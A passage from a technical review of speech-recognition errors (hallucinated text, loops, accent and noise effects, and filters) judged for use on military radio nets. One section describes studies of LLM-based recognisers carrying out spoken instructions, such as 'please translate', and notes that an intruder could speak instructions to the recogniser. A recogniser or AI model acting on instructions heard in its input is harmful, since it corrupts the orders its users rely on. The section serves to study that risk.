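The Republic of Singapore Air Force has done similar work on accented speech. In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on 37 hours of air traffic control speech with Southeast Asian accents from an internal repository. The WER fell from 122.55% to 9.82%. They also tested the fine-tuned model on ATCO2, which contains real traffic from several airports, and ATCOSIM, which contains simulated traffic with German, Swiss and French accents.

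| Recogniser | Southeast Asian accents | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, as released | 122.55% | 96.41% | 91.06% |
| Whisper small, fine-tuned on Southeast Asian accents | 9.82% | 57.35% | 51.11% |
| Whisper large-v3, as released | 93.40% | 78.96% | 80.35% |
| Whisper large-v3, fine-tuned on ATCO2 | 55.33% | 37.62% | 46.25% |

With a WER above 100%, the recogniser must have inserted many words. Some of the fall in WER probably reflects formatting rather than better recognition. Whisper tends to write "SQ321" where a transcriber might write out each digit, and a scoring program counts that as several mistakes. The original large-v3 also had a WER of about 80% on ATCOSIM, whose recordings come from simulators, so radio noise cannot be the main reason for error rates this high.

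Fine-tuned models lost much of their advantage on recordings from other countries. The Singapore model was better than the original Whisper on both foreign collections, but still got more than half the words wrong. Accent may be one reason, but the waypoints, airlines and local phrases also changed, and their effects cannot be separated. Wee and colleagues cite a survey in which the accuracy of recognisers on air traffic speech differed by up to 26.37% between accents. They do not report whether the same controllers appear in both the training and test recordings. If so, the error rate for a new controller would probably be higher than 9.82%.

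Training the large-v3 model in the last row on only two hours of ATCO2 recordings halved its WER on that collection. On ATCOSIM, an easier collection of simulated traffic, a purpose-built recogniser reached a WER of about 5.0% before Whisper, and a fine-tuned Whisper later reached 1.19%. Scores on simulated traffic are a poor guide to accuracy on a real channel.

An armed force could therefore get much better transcripts by training a model on a modest number of its own recordings, but Wee and colleagues warn that security rules may prevent this. They suggest using recordings from commercial airports instead, though in their own results, models trained on one set of air traffic speech did badly on another. Military call signs and codewords also change, sometimes daily, so a model trained on last month's call signs may write one of them in place of a new one.

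### Giving the recogniser a list of names

Another way to handle changing names is to tell the recogniser what it is likely to hear. Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace*, using 250 calls from pilots at an airfield without a control tower. The pilots announce their positions and plans to one another, in no fixed order and often with parts missing. A pilot may call the same aircraft "Cessna 23AB" or just "Skyhawk".

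The researchers transcribed the calls with OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe and passed the text to Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google. Gemma had to identify the aircraft and choose a label for the pilot's intent, such as landing on a particular runway. In one condition, both models also received the airport's name, its runways, common terms and 50 example calls with their labels. Each call came with a list of nearby aircraft, including their models and positions.

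| | Without the extra information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 60.55% | 33.97% |
| Correct aircraft | 63.6% | 94.8% |
| Correct intention | 32.8% | 82.8% |

The recogniser needed no further training, and the list could change with every call. A drone system could likewise supply the names of its vehicles and the places on the map. The two models received the information together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. The improvement may also depend on the recogniser, since Wee and colleagues report inconsistent gains from guiding Whisper with local terms.

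Sangeetha and colleagues conclude that a high word error rate matters little if a language model can still extract the meaning. That is reasonable for their purpose of predicting where other aircraft would go. But their system named the wrong aircraft in 13 of the 250 calls and chose the wrong intention in 43, which is far too many errors for a system that acts on orders.

### Is noise the main problem?

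Dargis, Znotins and colleagues (2026) collected authentic recordings of operational radio in Latvian, with narrow-band sound, channel faults, background noise, specialised terms and broken-off sentences. They tested adapted versions of Whisper and of MMS, a multilingual recogniser from Meta, and both did substantially worse than on the usual Latvian tests. Cleaning the audio made it sound better to people but often made the transcripts worse, as in the tests on medical recordings. Only a voice activity detector helped consistently.

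Dargis and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar speech caused more of the errors than poor sound did. The Chicago results support this, because the estimated audio quality of a transmission was only weakly related to its WER, and the relation nearly disappeared after fine-tuning. Wee and colleagues put more weight on noise, citing the gap between their best result and Whisper's scores on ordinary speech. Their evidence is weaker, since their recordings differed from ordinary speech in vocabulary and speaking rate as well as in noise. These findings would not hold on a channel so bad that words are missing.

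### What a low error rate can hide

A recogniser with a low word error rate (WER) can still get many of the words that identify a unit or a place wrong. Suppose it transcribes 1,000 messages of twelve words each, including three call sign digits per message. A WER of 5% means 600 errors in 12,000 words. If the routine phrases are easy and all the errors are in the call sign digits, one in five of those digits is wrong.

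In the Chicago study, the Nvidia model often wrote "for" for "four" and "to" for "two" before fine-tuning, mistakes that later software can easily repair. Whisper large-v3 frequently wrote "twenty" for "two" and "sixty" for "six". Some of these may be scoring errors, because a program converted written numbers back into words and could have turned "two two" into "twenty-two".

Fine-tuning halved the overall WER and removed many of these confusions, but the ten most common remaining errors included "six" for "two", "two" for "three" and "eleven" for "seven". Because each wrong word is a valid number, software cannot correct it by looking for the nearest permitted word. An operator would need separate error rates for numbers, call signs and place names. Wee and colleagues recommend measuring errors of meaning as well.

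### How far these recordings resemble a military net

Air traffic control is the closest match to military tasking in vocabulary. Its messages combine a call sign, an action and some numbers, as an order to a drone does, and international rules standardise the wording. Police officers in Chicago speak more loosely and use street names and local codes, which is probably closer to how an infantry platoon talks under pressure. Pilots at the airfield without a tower speak more loosely still, but they announce their own plans rather than give orders.

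Stress is harder to compare because the aviation tapes record routine work, and the police recordings mix emergencies with many identity checks. None of the recogniser tests reports separate results for frightened or exhausted speakers, so the figures probably underestimate the errors in combat.

None of these channels was deliberately jammed. The closest equivalent was two people transmitting at once, which partly covered 1.6% of the Kansas City transmissions and blocked another 0.3%. Controllers also had to repeat 5.5% of the transmissions that carried instructions because the pilot did not answer promptly. The frequency was in use 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour. It was busiest in bad weather and complex traffic, when pilots most needed to speak. Someone jamming the channel can also choose to interfere at those times, and can continue for as long as they like.

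The police recordings came from a public website, and anyone with a suitable receiver can listen to civilian air traffic control. Military radios usually encrypt speech, which means sending it as digital data. Civil aviation mostly uses analogue voice, which degrades more gradually than digital speech as the signal weakens. A model fine-tuned on speech with one kind of distortion may not transcribe the other accurately.

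The speakers in all these recordings were talking to other people rather than to a machine. A commander who knows a machine is listening may speak more slowly and use simpler sentences, which would make transcription easier. But commanders may quickly lose that habit under fire.

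## Laboratory tests on silence, noise and missing audio

A working radio channel carries no speech for much of the time. A recogniser listening continuously to the Kansas City air traffic frequency would have spent nearly two-thirds of its time on audio whose correct transcript is empty. Researchers test this case by giving recognisers recordings without speech and counting how often they produce text. They also cut pieces out of real speech, as a weak signal does, and count the words the recognisers write for the missing parts.

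### Three hundred thousand recordings without speech

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested Whisper large-v3 on non-speech audio at the AGH University of Krakow. They collected 301,317 sound files, most of them from AudioSet. They used the labels to remove every file that might contain a voice, and they removed all music because the labels did not reliably separate songs from instrumental pieces. They added 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise, lasting between 0.1 and 30 seconds. The model transcribed the remaining files with the language fixed to English, and the researchers ignored any output that consisted only of punctuation.

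Whisper produced words for 121,378 of the files (40.3%). "Thank you" made up 25% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%. One output was an obscene threat. There were 41,231 different texts, and all but 1,270 of them appeared only once. These one-off texts make up about a third of the outputs, and a list of known phrases would be unlikely to contain them.

The length of a recording strongly affected how often Whisper invented text. The researchers cut or extended 200 of the files to fixed lengths and transcribed them again. Whisper produced text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at 20 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. Only the pattern is informative, because these files were unusually prone to invented text, with 70.5% producing it at their original length. The pattern suggests that an accidental press of the transmit button, which sends a second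 of engine noise, is riskier than ten seconds of the same noise. Changing the length of a sound also often changed the text Whisper produced. The type of sound mattered less, with rates between 31.4% for background sounds and 48.9% for sounds whose source was unclear.

### An order followed by noise

The researchers then added sounds before real speech, after it, or both, which is closer to what happens when a platoon leader keeps the button down after giving an order. They used 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, lasting ten seconds on average, and the added sounds were 9 decibels weaker than the speech. The table shows how often a loop or a known invented phrase appeared in the transcript.

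| Length of each added sound | Transcripts with a loop or known phrase |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% |

The real rates are probably higher, because the count missed any invented text that was neither a loop nor on the researchers' list. Adding silence led to invented text in 17.1% of transcripts, compared with 21.1% for added sound, averaged over the lengths tested. Speech at the start of a recording therefore does not prevent invented text later in the transcript. The invented words follow a correct transcript of the order, so a language model has no obvious sign of where the commander stopped speaking.

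Holding the button for an extra second did almost no harm, but a stuck button would be harmful. A system could cut the recording soon after the speaker stops, but it would need a voice activity detector to find that point.

### Why published rates for one model differ

Zolkepli tested several versions of Whisper on three sets of recordings without speech. One contained 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room, at six noise levels and seven durations. Large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of these clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips, and 89.9% of 1,168 other clips whose labels ruled out voices. Including outputs without words, such as a single full stop, raised the rate to 100% on all three sets.

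Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 99.9% or 100% of Zolkepli's 4,421 real recordings without voices; the paper gives both figures. Zolkepli chose the recordings because they had made a recogniser fail, so the result does not estimate how often Whisper fails on such audio. The collection is useful for measuring whether a change to the model helps.

The rate is also high for recordings that nobody selected in this way. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a study of sound monitoring for assisted living, includes 138 stretches of real-world audio in which three voice activity detectors all found no speech. Whisper produced words for 94.9% of them, 2.1 words on average. Some may contain faint speech that all three detectors missed, but probably not many.

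The next table compares published rates for large-v3.

| Study | Recordings | What counts as invented text | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Any output | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Clip passes a filter with two conditions | 95.98% |
| *Hallucination Space Projection* | UrbanSound8K | Text left after a filter with one condition | 76.08% |
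| Zolkepli | FSD50K, voices removed | Words | 89.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | FSD50K, voices and music removed | Clip passes a filter with two conditions | 73.6% |
| *Hallucination Space Projection* | FSD50K, voices and music removed | Text left after a filter with one condition | 21.35% |
| Barański and colleagues | Mixed sounds, silence and noise | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |

Zolkepli writes that published rates for the same model on the same audio differ more than tenfold depending on whether a study counts outputs without words. In his own results for OpenAI's models, this choice changes the rate by less than a factor of two (at most, from 59.5% to 100%), so most of the gap must have other causes.

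The filter in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* discards a text whenever Whisper's "no speech" score is above 0.6. Aparin and colleagues, like OpenAI's software, discard a text only if its average probability is also low, so a phrase with a high average probability survives. Their rule checks only these two scores, not the text, so it could even count a clip for which Whisper wrote nothing. The 21.35% figure may also be a mistake, because the paper gives exactly the same rate for the small version of Whisper.

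Decoding settings also affect how often transcripts are faulty. Radford and colleagues kept five candidate texts during decoding to reduce loops, but when Barański and colleagues did the same on speech with added sounds, the share of faulty transcripts rose from 19.5% to 28.2%. The share with a loop stayed at about 15%, while the share with a known invented phrase rose from 5% to 15%. A text such as "thank you for watching" has a high total probability, so a wider search is more likely to find it.

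Larger models are not consistently better or worse. In one measurement by Aparin and colleagues, the small Whisper model had a lower rate of invented text than large-v3 on city noise (67.0% compared with 95.2%), but on their FSD50K clips it had a higher rate (80.8% compared with 73.6%). An armed force could not predict the rate on its own channel from these figures. It would have to record the channel when nobody is speaking and run the recogniser on that recording with the settings it intends to use.

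### When pieces of the message are missing

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on speech they had damaged with noise, echo, inserted silence or masking. Masking replaces several pieces of a recording with silence, much as happens when a radio link loses part of a message. They used about 26,470 recordings from Fair-Speech, a collection in which Americans read prompted sentences, and about 16,400 from another collection of read speech.

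Missing audio caused far more errors than noise. When the noise was as loud as the speech, the word error rate (WER) of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recogniser built on a pretrained language model, rose from 4.7% to 7.4%. With 30% of the audio masked, it rose to 33.9%. The table gives the results for 30% masking on Fair-Speech.

| Recogniser | WER, undamaged | WER, masked | Inserted words, masked | Share of insertions in loops |
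|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 11.5% | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.8% | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.0% | 38.4% | 10,187 | 49–57% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 6.6% | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.7% | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% |

The loop share for Granite-Speech-8B is a range because the paper gives one for two sizes of the model.

Whisper small inserted about two words per recording on average, and the Qwen3 recogniser about one word in every 20 recordings. Whisper's behaviour is very uneven, since a single loop of repeated text can run to hundreds of words, and a fairly small number of recordings may account for most of its total. The settings also exaggerate the difference between the models. Whisper could write up to 440 tokens per recording and Qwen3 up to 256. The researchers also always took the most likely token and left out the step in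 which OpenAI's software transcribes a repetitive passage again with more randomness.

Still, these differences in settings cannot explain a 38-fold gap. A stronger language prior does not explain it either, because the Qwen3 recogniser has a language model trained on far more text than Whisper's decoder. Ginjala and colleagues point to how each model compresses the audio before the decoder receives it. Granite-Speech compresses it heavily and loops like Whisper, although it also has a pretrained language model. Qwen3 compresses it least and hardly loops at all. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate its effect from that of the design.

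The Qwen3 recogniser inserted few words, and these were of a different kind. A program classed 54% of them as function words such as "the", which make a sentence read smoothly, and 44% as words that carry meaning. Smoothing may be a bigger problem for orders than a loop, because an operator or a simple program can easily spot a phrase repeated a hundred times but cannot tell from a smooth transcript that part of the message is missing.

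A recogniser that inserts few words can also still lose part of an order. One that transcribed the remaining audio perfectly and left the gaps empty would have a WER of around 30%, and Qwen3's rate was only slightly higher. Since Qwen3 inserted so few words, nearly all its errors must be missing or replaced words. A missing "not" would reverse the meaning of an order, as it does with push-to-talk clipping.

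Inserting long silences into recordings had erratic effects on Whisper large-v3. When the silence was three-quarters as long as the speech, the word error rate rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers with English accents but fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for speakers with Indian accents. The groups had only 381 and 511 recordings, so a few long loops of repeated text could produce these changes. A test with a few hundred messages could therefore make the same recogniser look safe for one unit and dangerous for another.

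### Recognisers that follow spoken instructions

The pretrained language model inside a recogniser such as Qwen3-ASR learned to follow instructions as well as to predict text. If a speaker says "please translate", the recogniser should write those words down, but it may translate the rest of the sentence instead. In *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this error in Qwen3-ASR, Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and GLM-ASR.

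The test recordings contained mixed Chinese and English speech, some synthetic and some from public collections of real speech. Some instructions were audible in the recording, and others were in the accompanying written prompt. A language model compared each transcript with the correct text and flagged cases in which the recogniser had carried out the instruction, translated words without being asked, repeated text in a loop, or dropped most of the speech. One person checked 400 of the flagged cases and agreed with 93.3%.

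For each type of failure they tested in a model, the researchers kept 400 examples from the synthetic set and 400 from the set based on public recordings, for a total of 8,800. The collection shows that all four models can fail in these ways, but it does not measure how often they do so on ordinary speech.

The researchers also tried a repair that needs no retraining. At each step, the recogniser keeps only tokens that are at least 55% as probable as the most likely one, then picks the one that best matches the audio, according to a score computed from the model's own representation of the sound. With this repair, the program that flags failures no longer flagged 3,997 of the 8,800 cases, but only 1,152 of those (13% of all the failures) had become faithful transcripts. Most of the rest of the 3,997 had become ordinary transcription errors. Accuracy on normal speech hardly changed.

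*Granite-speech* (2025), a paper by the model's developers, reports a more reassuring result. The developers paired harmful written instructions with recordings, some of which contained only faint noise, and the model repeated the instructions word for word without carrying them out. This does not contradict the finding by Kuang and colleagues, because these instructions were written rather than spoken and asked for harmful content, which developers train models to refuse. That training would not lead a model to refuse a harmless instruction such as "Please translate". When the recording contained only noise, the repeated instruction was also a hallucinated transcript.

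Military speech consists largely of instructions, but a recogniser could not carry out most of them, such as an order to hold at a ridge. The risk is greater with phrases about the message itself, such as "disregard my last" or "say again all after ridge", which a recogniser might treat as requests to delete or repeat text. Nobody appears to have tested such phrases. Someone who broke into the channel could also deliberately speak an instruction to the recogniser.

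### Filters around the recogniser

Developers can leave the recogniser unchanged and filter its input or output. Barański and colleagues compared the usual methods on speech with added sounds from a collection they had not used before. The table gives their results for cases where the sound did not overlap the speech.

| Method | Transcripts with a loop or known phrase | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
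| Whisper's option to skip silences over 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| Voice activity detector (WebRTC) | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Voice activity detector (Silero) | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Loop removal and phrase blocklist | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, loop removal and blocklist | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The blocklist's rate was 0.0% because the researchers counted the same loops and phrases that the filter removes. Word error rate is a fairer measure, on which Silero was clearly the best single method. The choice of detector evidently matters a great deal, since WebRTC left most of the faulty transcripts in place. Removing the noise with a separate program did not help.

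The speech in this test was clean and louder than the added sounds, so it was easy to detect. In the assisted-living recordings, three detectors gave different estimates of how much of the audio contained speech: 8.5% for Silero, 12.9% for WebRTC and 20.0% for CRDNN. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* has no correct labels for these recordings, so it cannot show which detector was right. If the highest estimate was correct, Silero would have discarded more than half the speech.

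Phrase blocklists that remove more invented text also risk deleting more real speech. To limit that risk, Barański and colleagues listed only phrases that are rare in ordinary English. This excluded "thank you", which made up a quarter of all the invented text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* tested a shorter list drawn from 1,200 clips, which reduced the average hallucination rate for large-v3 only from 47% to 44%. Zolkepli found that a longer list works well only on audio already known to contain no speech. On clips with speech, roughly a fifth of the transcripts exactly matched an entry on his list, and a filter would have deleted them whether or not somebody had spoken the words.

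The no-speech threshold is easy to adjust, but how much lowering it helps depends on the model. For the medium-sized Whisper model, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 reduced the rate of invented text from 29.5% to 13.1%, while the share of audiobook recordings that the software discarded rose from 0.14% to 0.80%. For large-v3, lowering it to 0.5 reduced the rate of invented text only from 47% to 46%.

Some of these protections are lost when a developer moves Whisper to vLLM, because the no-speech threshold, the probability threshold and the compression test for loops belong to the program that OpenAI wrote around the model. According to Zolkepli, vLLM also has no setting to stop Whisper from using its earlier text as context. A developer who knows that voice activity detectors and blocklists are needed can still add them, because they are separate programs that run before or after any recogniser.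 Zolkepli therefore goes too far in arguing that they are lost in the same way.

### Retraining a recogniser to write nothing

Developers can change the model itself by training it further on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues trained a few of Whisper's attention heads this way, and two Malay versions of Whisper were trained partly on similar examples. The newer Malay version, based on Whisper turbo, wrote words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips and 9.3% of his 1,168 non-speech clips.

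The model also wrote nothing for 58.0% of recordings in which somebody repeated a word or sound several times. If it did the same with "abort, abort, abort", the order would be missing from the transcript. Zolkepli concludes that the model had become less likely to write anything at all, rather than having learned to recognise silence.

Zolkepli tested a remedy on Whisper large-v3 using two sets of training examples. Both sets paired noise, music and silence with empty transcripts and included some ordinary speech. One set also had 22,845 recordings of synthetic voices saying phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so that the model has to use the sound to decide whether to write the phrase. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in these recordings. Adding them reduced the share of voice-free clips for which the model wrote words in 31 pairs,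 and raised the share of spoken phrases that it transcribed correctly in 32.

| Model | Words on 42 silent clips | Words on 4,421 voice-free clips | Spoken phrases recovered | WER on audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Best model trained with the spoken phrases | 2.4% | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |
| Quietest model trained without them | Not given | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% |

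The 2.4% figure on silence is one failure in 42 clips, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13% even if the clips were independent. Zolkepli also picked this model from 66 candidates by their scores on the same benchmark, which makes a lucky result more likely. The 47.8% figure is based on far more clips and means that the model still wrote words for nearly half the recordings on which Whisper had failed. The model's average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%, a serious drawback for a multinational force.

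*Grounded in Sound* (2026) describes another approach, in which a separate, fixed model acts as an acoustic judge during training. The researchers tested the trained recogniser on noise that matched the loudness, pauses and frequency balance of speech but contained no recognisable words. It wrote 85 to 90% less than it did for the original speech. When they gave it a different real utterance of the same length, it wrote about as much as usual. It was therefore responding to whether the sound contained intelligible words, and not just to volume as a simple voice activity detector might. But a version trained with the judge's weight set to zero behaved similarly, so the judge may have contributed little to this result.

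### Fewer invented orders, more lost ones

Changes that make a recogniser quieter often make it delete real speech. Zolkepli found that, across five versions of Whisper, those that wrote less over noise also recovered fewer spoken phrases (a correlation of 0.63), but five models are too few to establish a trend. The two Malay versions had lost much of their ability in other languages, and most of the test phrases were not in Malay or English. The older Malay model recovered the fewest phrases (31.3%) but still wrote words for 76.0% of the non-speech clips, so silence cannot explain its low recovery. His matched pairs are better evidence, because the quietest models trained without spoken phrases missed speech that Whisper had previously recognised.

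The figures in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* illustrate how the exchange might look on a radio channel. Suppose Whisper large-v3 receives 1,000 clips of noise and 1,000 spoken orders, and handles the noise as it did the study's non-speech clips and the orders as it did audiobook speech. The results would be as follows.

| Method | Noise clips with invented text | Orders discarded |
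|---|---|---|
| Whisper's "no speech" filter | 472 | Fewer than 1 |
| Voice activity detector before Whisper | 52 | 0 |
| Decoder values changed only when the "no speech" score is raised | 41 | 29 |
| Decoder values always changed | 9 | 105 |

The voice activity detector reduced invented text without losing any speech, and it lowered the WER on the easier audiobook recordings from 4.06% to 2.67%. A second program with different information can therefore reduce both invented text and missed speech, whereas adjusting how readily one model writes text mostly trades one error for the other. On a noisy radio, the detector would probably discard some orders, and these tests do not measure how many.

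Which error is worse depends partly on whether the system loses all or part of an order. If the software discards the whole order, the commander hears no readback and can repeat the order. If it drops only a condition at the end, the readback sounds complete and the commander may not notice the loss. The studies mostly count discarded recordings, so they mainly measure the loss that is easier to correct.

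One proposal from the research on decoder changes is to flag uncertain clips for a person to check instead of deleting them. In the example above, the gentler method would flag about 959 noise clips along with the 29 real orders, so a reviewer would hear roughly 33 noise clips for each order. A push-to-talk system can reduce the number of clips to review because it detects when somebody presses the button. It could ignore an empty transcript from an open microphone but request a repeat when a deliberate transmission produces no text.

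## Invented text found in everyday use

The laboratory rates come from recordings that researchers chose or altered to make a recogniser fail. An audit uses ordinary recordings of people talking and counts the sentences in the software's transcripts that nobody said.

### Thirteen thousand sentences

The best-known audit, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), used nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, taken from the research archive AphasiaBank. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest formed a control group. Interviewers asked them to talk about their lives, describe pictures or retell a fairy tale. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, averaging ten seconds, and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service with its default settings.

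The researchers transcribed the same recordings twice, in April and May 2023, because they expected real speech to produce much the same text each time and invented text to vary. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began "Take the bread and add butter", but the April version went on to mention a mixing bowl and softened butter, and the May version something to dip in egg wash. A program flagged segments whose two transcripts differed by more than a word or so and were longer than the human transcript, and the researchers checked these by hand.

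The researchers confirmed invented text in at least one run for 187 segments, or 1.4%. The paper gives this as the share of transcripts, but it is the share of segments. Across both runs, 312 of 26,280 transcripts were faulty, or 1.2%. Both figures are probably too low, because the method misses invented text that was identical in both runs, which is most likely with stock phrases, and invented text that replaced speech without making the transcript longer. The researchers also left out text in other languages.

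The invented text varied between runs even though the researchers had left the randomness setting at its default of zero, which should give nearly identical text. The researchers suggest that Whisper relies too heavily on language modelling. A simpler explanation is that Whisper's software retranscribes doubtful passages with more randomness, whatever the initial setting.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 faulty transcripts harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% contained false authority, such as a web address or thanks to viewers. The last group includes "Thank you for watching!", so not all of the 38% were dangerous. Some of the others would be alarming on a military net. When one person said that a firefighter or other rescuer might be coming, Whisper added that a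 worker had "sustained critical shock", which could pass for a casualty report. The invented words usually followed an accurate transcript of the real ones, so a reader would have little reason to doubt them.

### The link to pauses

Whisper invented text for 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. People with aphasia pause more, and their recordings had no detectable voice 41% of the time, compared with 15% for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that background noise during these pauses causes Whisper to invent text.

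The evidence linking pauses to invented text is modest. Within each group, segments with invented text had only a slightly larger share of time without speech than other segments (42.4% compared with 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% compared with 15.4% for the control group). In the researchers' statistical model, raising that share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of invented text by about 28%, while adding ten words increases them by about 75%. When they matched speakers by age, education and similar traits, the number of seconds without speech still predicted invented text, but the share did not. The length of a message may therefore matter as much as its pauses.

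### Other services and later versions

The researchers also sent the 187 segments to two Google recognisers and to services from Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. They found no comparable invented text and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The test cannot support that conclusion, because the researchers had chosen only segments on which Whisper had failed. Another service might fail on different segments, and only a search through its transcripts of all 13,140 segments would show this.

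In December 2023, Whisper still invented text for 12 of the 187 segments. The same segments had produced inventions in 83% of the spring runs, so the drop is too large to be chance. The researchers attribute it to updates that OpenAI made in late November. They also re-ran 250 segments picked at random from the whole set and found a new invention in one transcript.

The figures of about 1% therefore describe a service from spring 2023. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) has since reported that OpenAI's latest small transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than the second version of Whisper in an internal test on background noise and speech with gaps. The post gives neither the number of recordings nor the absolute rates, so the new model could still invent text in one clip in a thousand or one in twenty.

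OpenAI has deprecated that model and its hosted version of Whisper, and plans to shut both down on 26 February 2027. The downloadable versions of Whisper will remain in use, and an armed force that needs an offline recogniser would be more likely to choose one of those. In the Dutch study *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), the later large-v3 version had a word error rate (WER) of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for healthy speakers. The highest individual error rates came from large hallucinations and from speech that Whisper wrongly treated as silence.

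The newer models also let developers supply a list of keywords they expect to hear, much as researchers gave a recogniser the names of nearby aircraft, and this has introduced another kind of invented text. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) tells developers to test for "keyword hallucination", in which the transcript contains a listed word that nobody spoke. If the list contains the names of a platoon's drones, the invented word would be the name of a drone that can be given orders.

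### Whisper in hospitals

In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported in the Associated Press investigation *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that hospitals were using Whisper widely. Over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that Nabla built on Whisper, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The company said that it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. However, its tool deleted the original audio, so nobody could later check a note against what the patient had said.

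The article gives no count of errors in patient records and describes no injured patient. Its evidence on frequency comes from a researcher studying public meetings, who found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and a developer who found it in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. Neither report comes with a published method. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the article and that paper are not fully independent.

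The figures of eight in ten and 1% can both be true because the first counts whole recordings and the second counts sentences. *Psychotic Whisper*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calculates that at 1% per segment, a recording of 100 segments has only a 37% chance of containing no invented text (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). By the same arithmetic, a meeting of 160 segments has a 20% chance, so eight in ten transcripts of that length would contain invented text. This assumes that inventions are spread evenly. They probably cluster in poor recordings, in which case fewer recordings would be affected.

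OpenAI's *Whisper*, the description published with the downloadable model, says that transcripts may include text "not actually spoken in the audio input". It recommends against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and urges users to test it thoroughly in their own setting first. For the hosted service, OpenAI told Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, that its policies prohibit use in certain high-stakes decisions. An order to a drone seems to be the kind of use this advice is meant to cover, but the advice for the downloadable model is only a recommendation, and anyone can run the model.

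Medical note-taking software, often called an AI scribe, has continued to spread. According to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*, Ontario's auditor general reported in May 2026 that all 20 products approved by the province had made mistakes, including fabrications, in procurement tests. The responsible minister replied that these were tests, not real appointments, although around 5,000 doctors were using such products. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* described a case from findings by Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog. A patient's scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage, but the software recorded the damage as present, an error similar to dropping the "not" from an order.

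These cases provide weaker evidence about speech recognition than the audit does. A scribe transcribes the conversation and then uses a language model to write the note, so either step may have caused an error.

### Seven recognisers on earnings calls

*HALAS* tested whether newer recognisers, including some from other companies, also invent text on real speech. It ran seven of them on 119 hours of earnings calls, in which company managers discuss their results with investors. The speakers came from 27 countries, and the audio was not cleaned or altered for the test.

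The calls came in 57,390 segments, too many to check by hand, so the researchers picked those on which the recognisers disagreed most. Two paid annotators listened to each selected segment and marked any words with no basis in the audio, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87). The final collection has 3,611 segments.

| Recogniser | Segments with invented text | Segments with a loop | WER |
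|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 1.3% | 74.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 0.5% | 31.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 29.4% | 0.9% | 37.3% |
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 0.6% | 41.1% |
| Nvidia Canary-1B | 33.6% | 0.9% | 48.5% |
| Nvidia Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 3.1% | 110.5% |
| Nvidia Parakeet | 33.7% | 0.2% | 42.9% |

All three Nvidia models invented text, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's models. Parakeet, a transducer, inserted few words on Chicago police radio, but here it invented text more often than Whisper large-v3. CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper large-v2 with further training, invented text half as often as the original.

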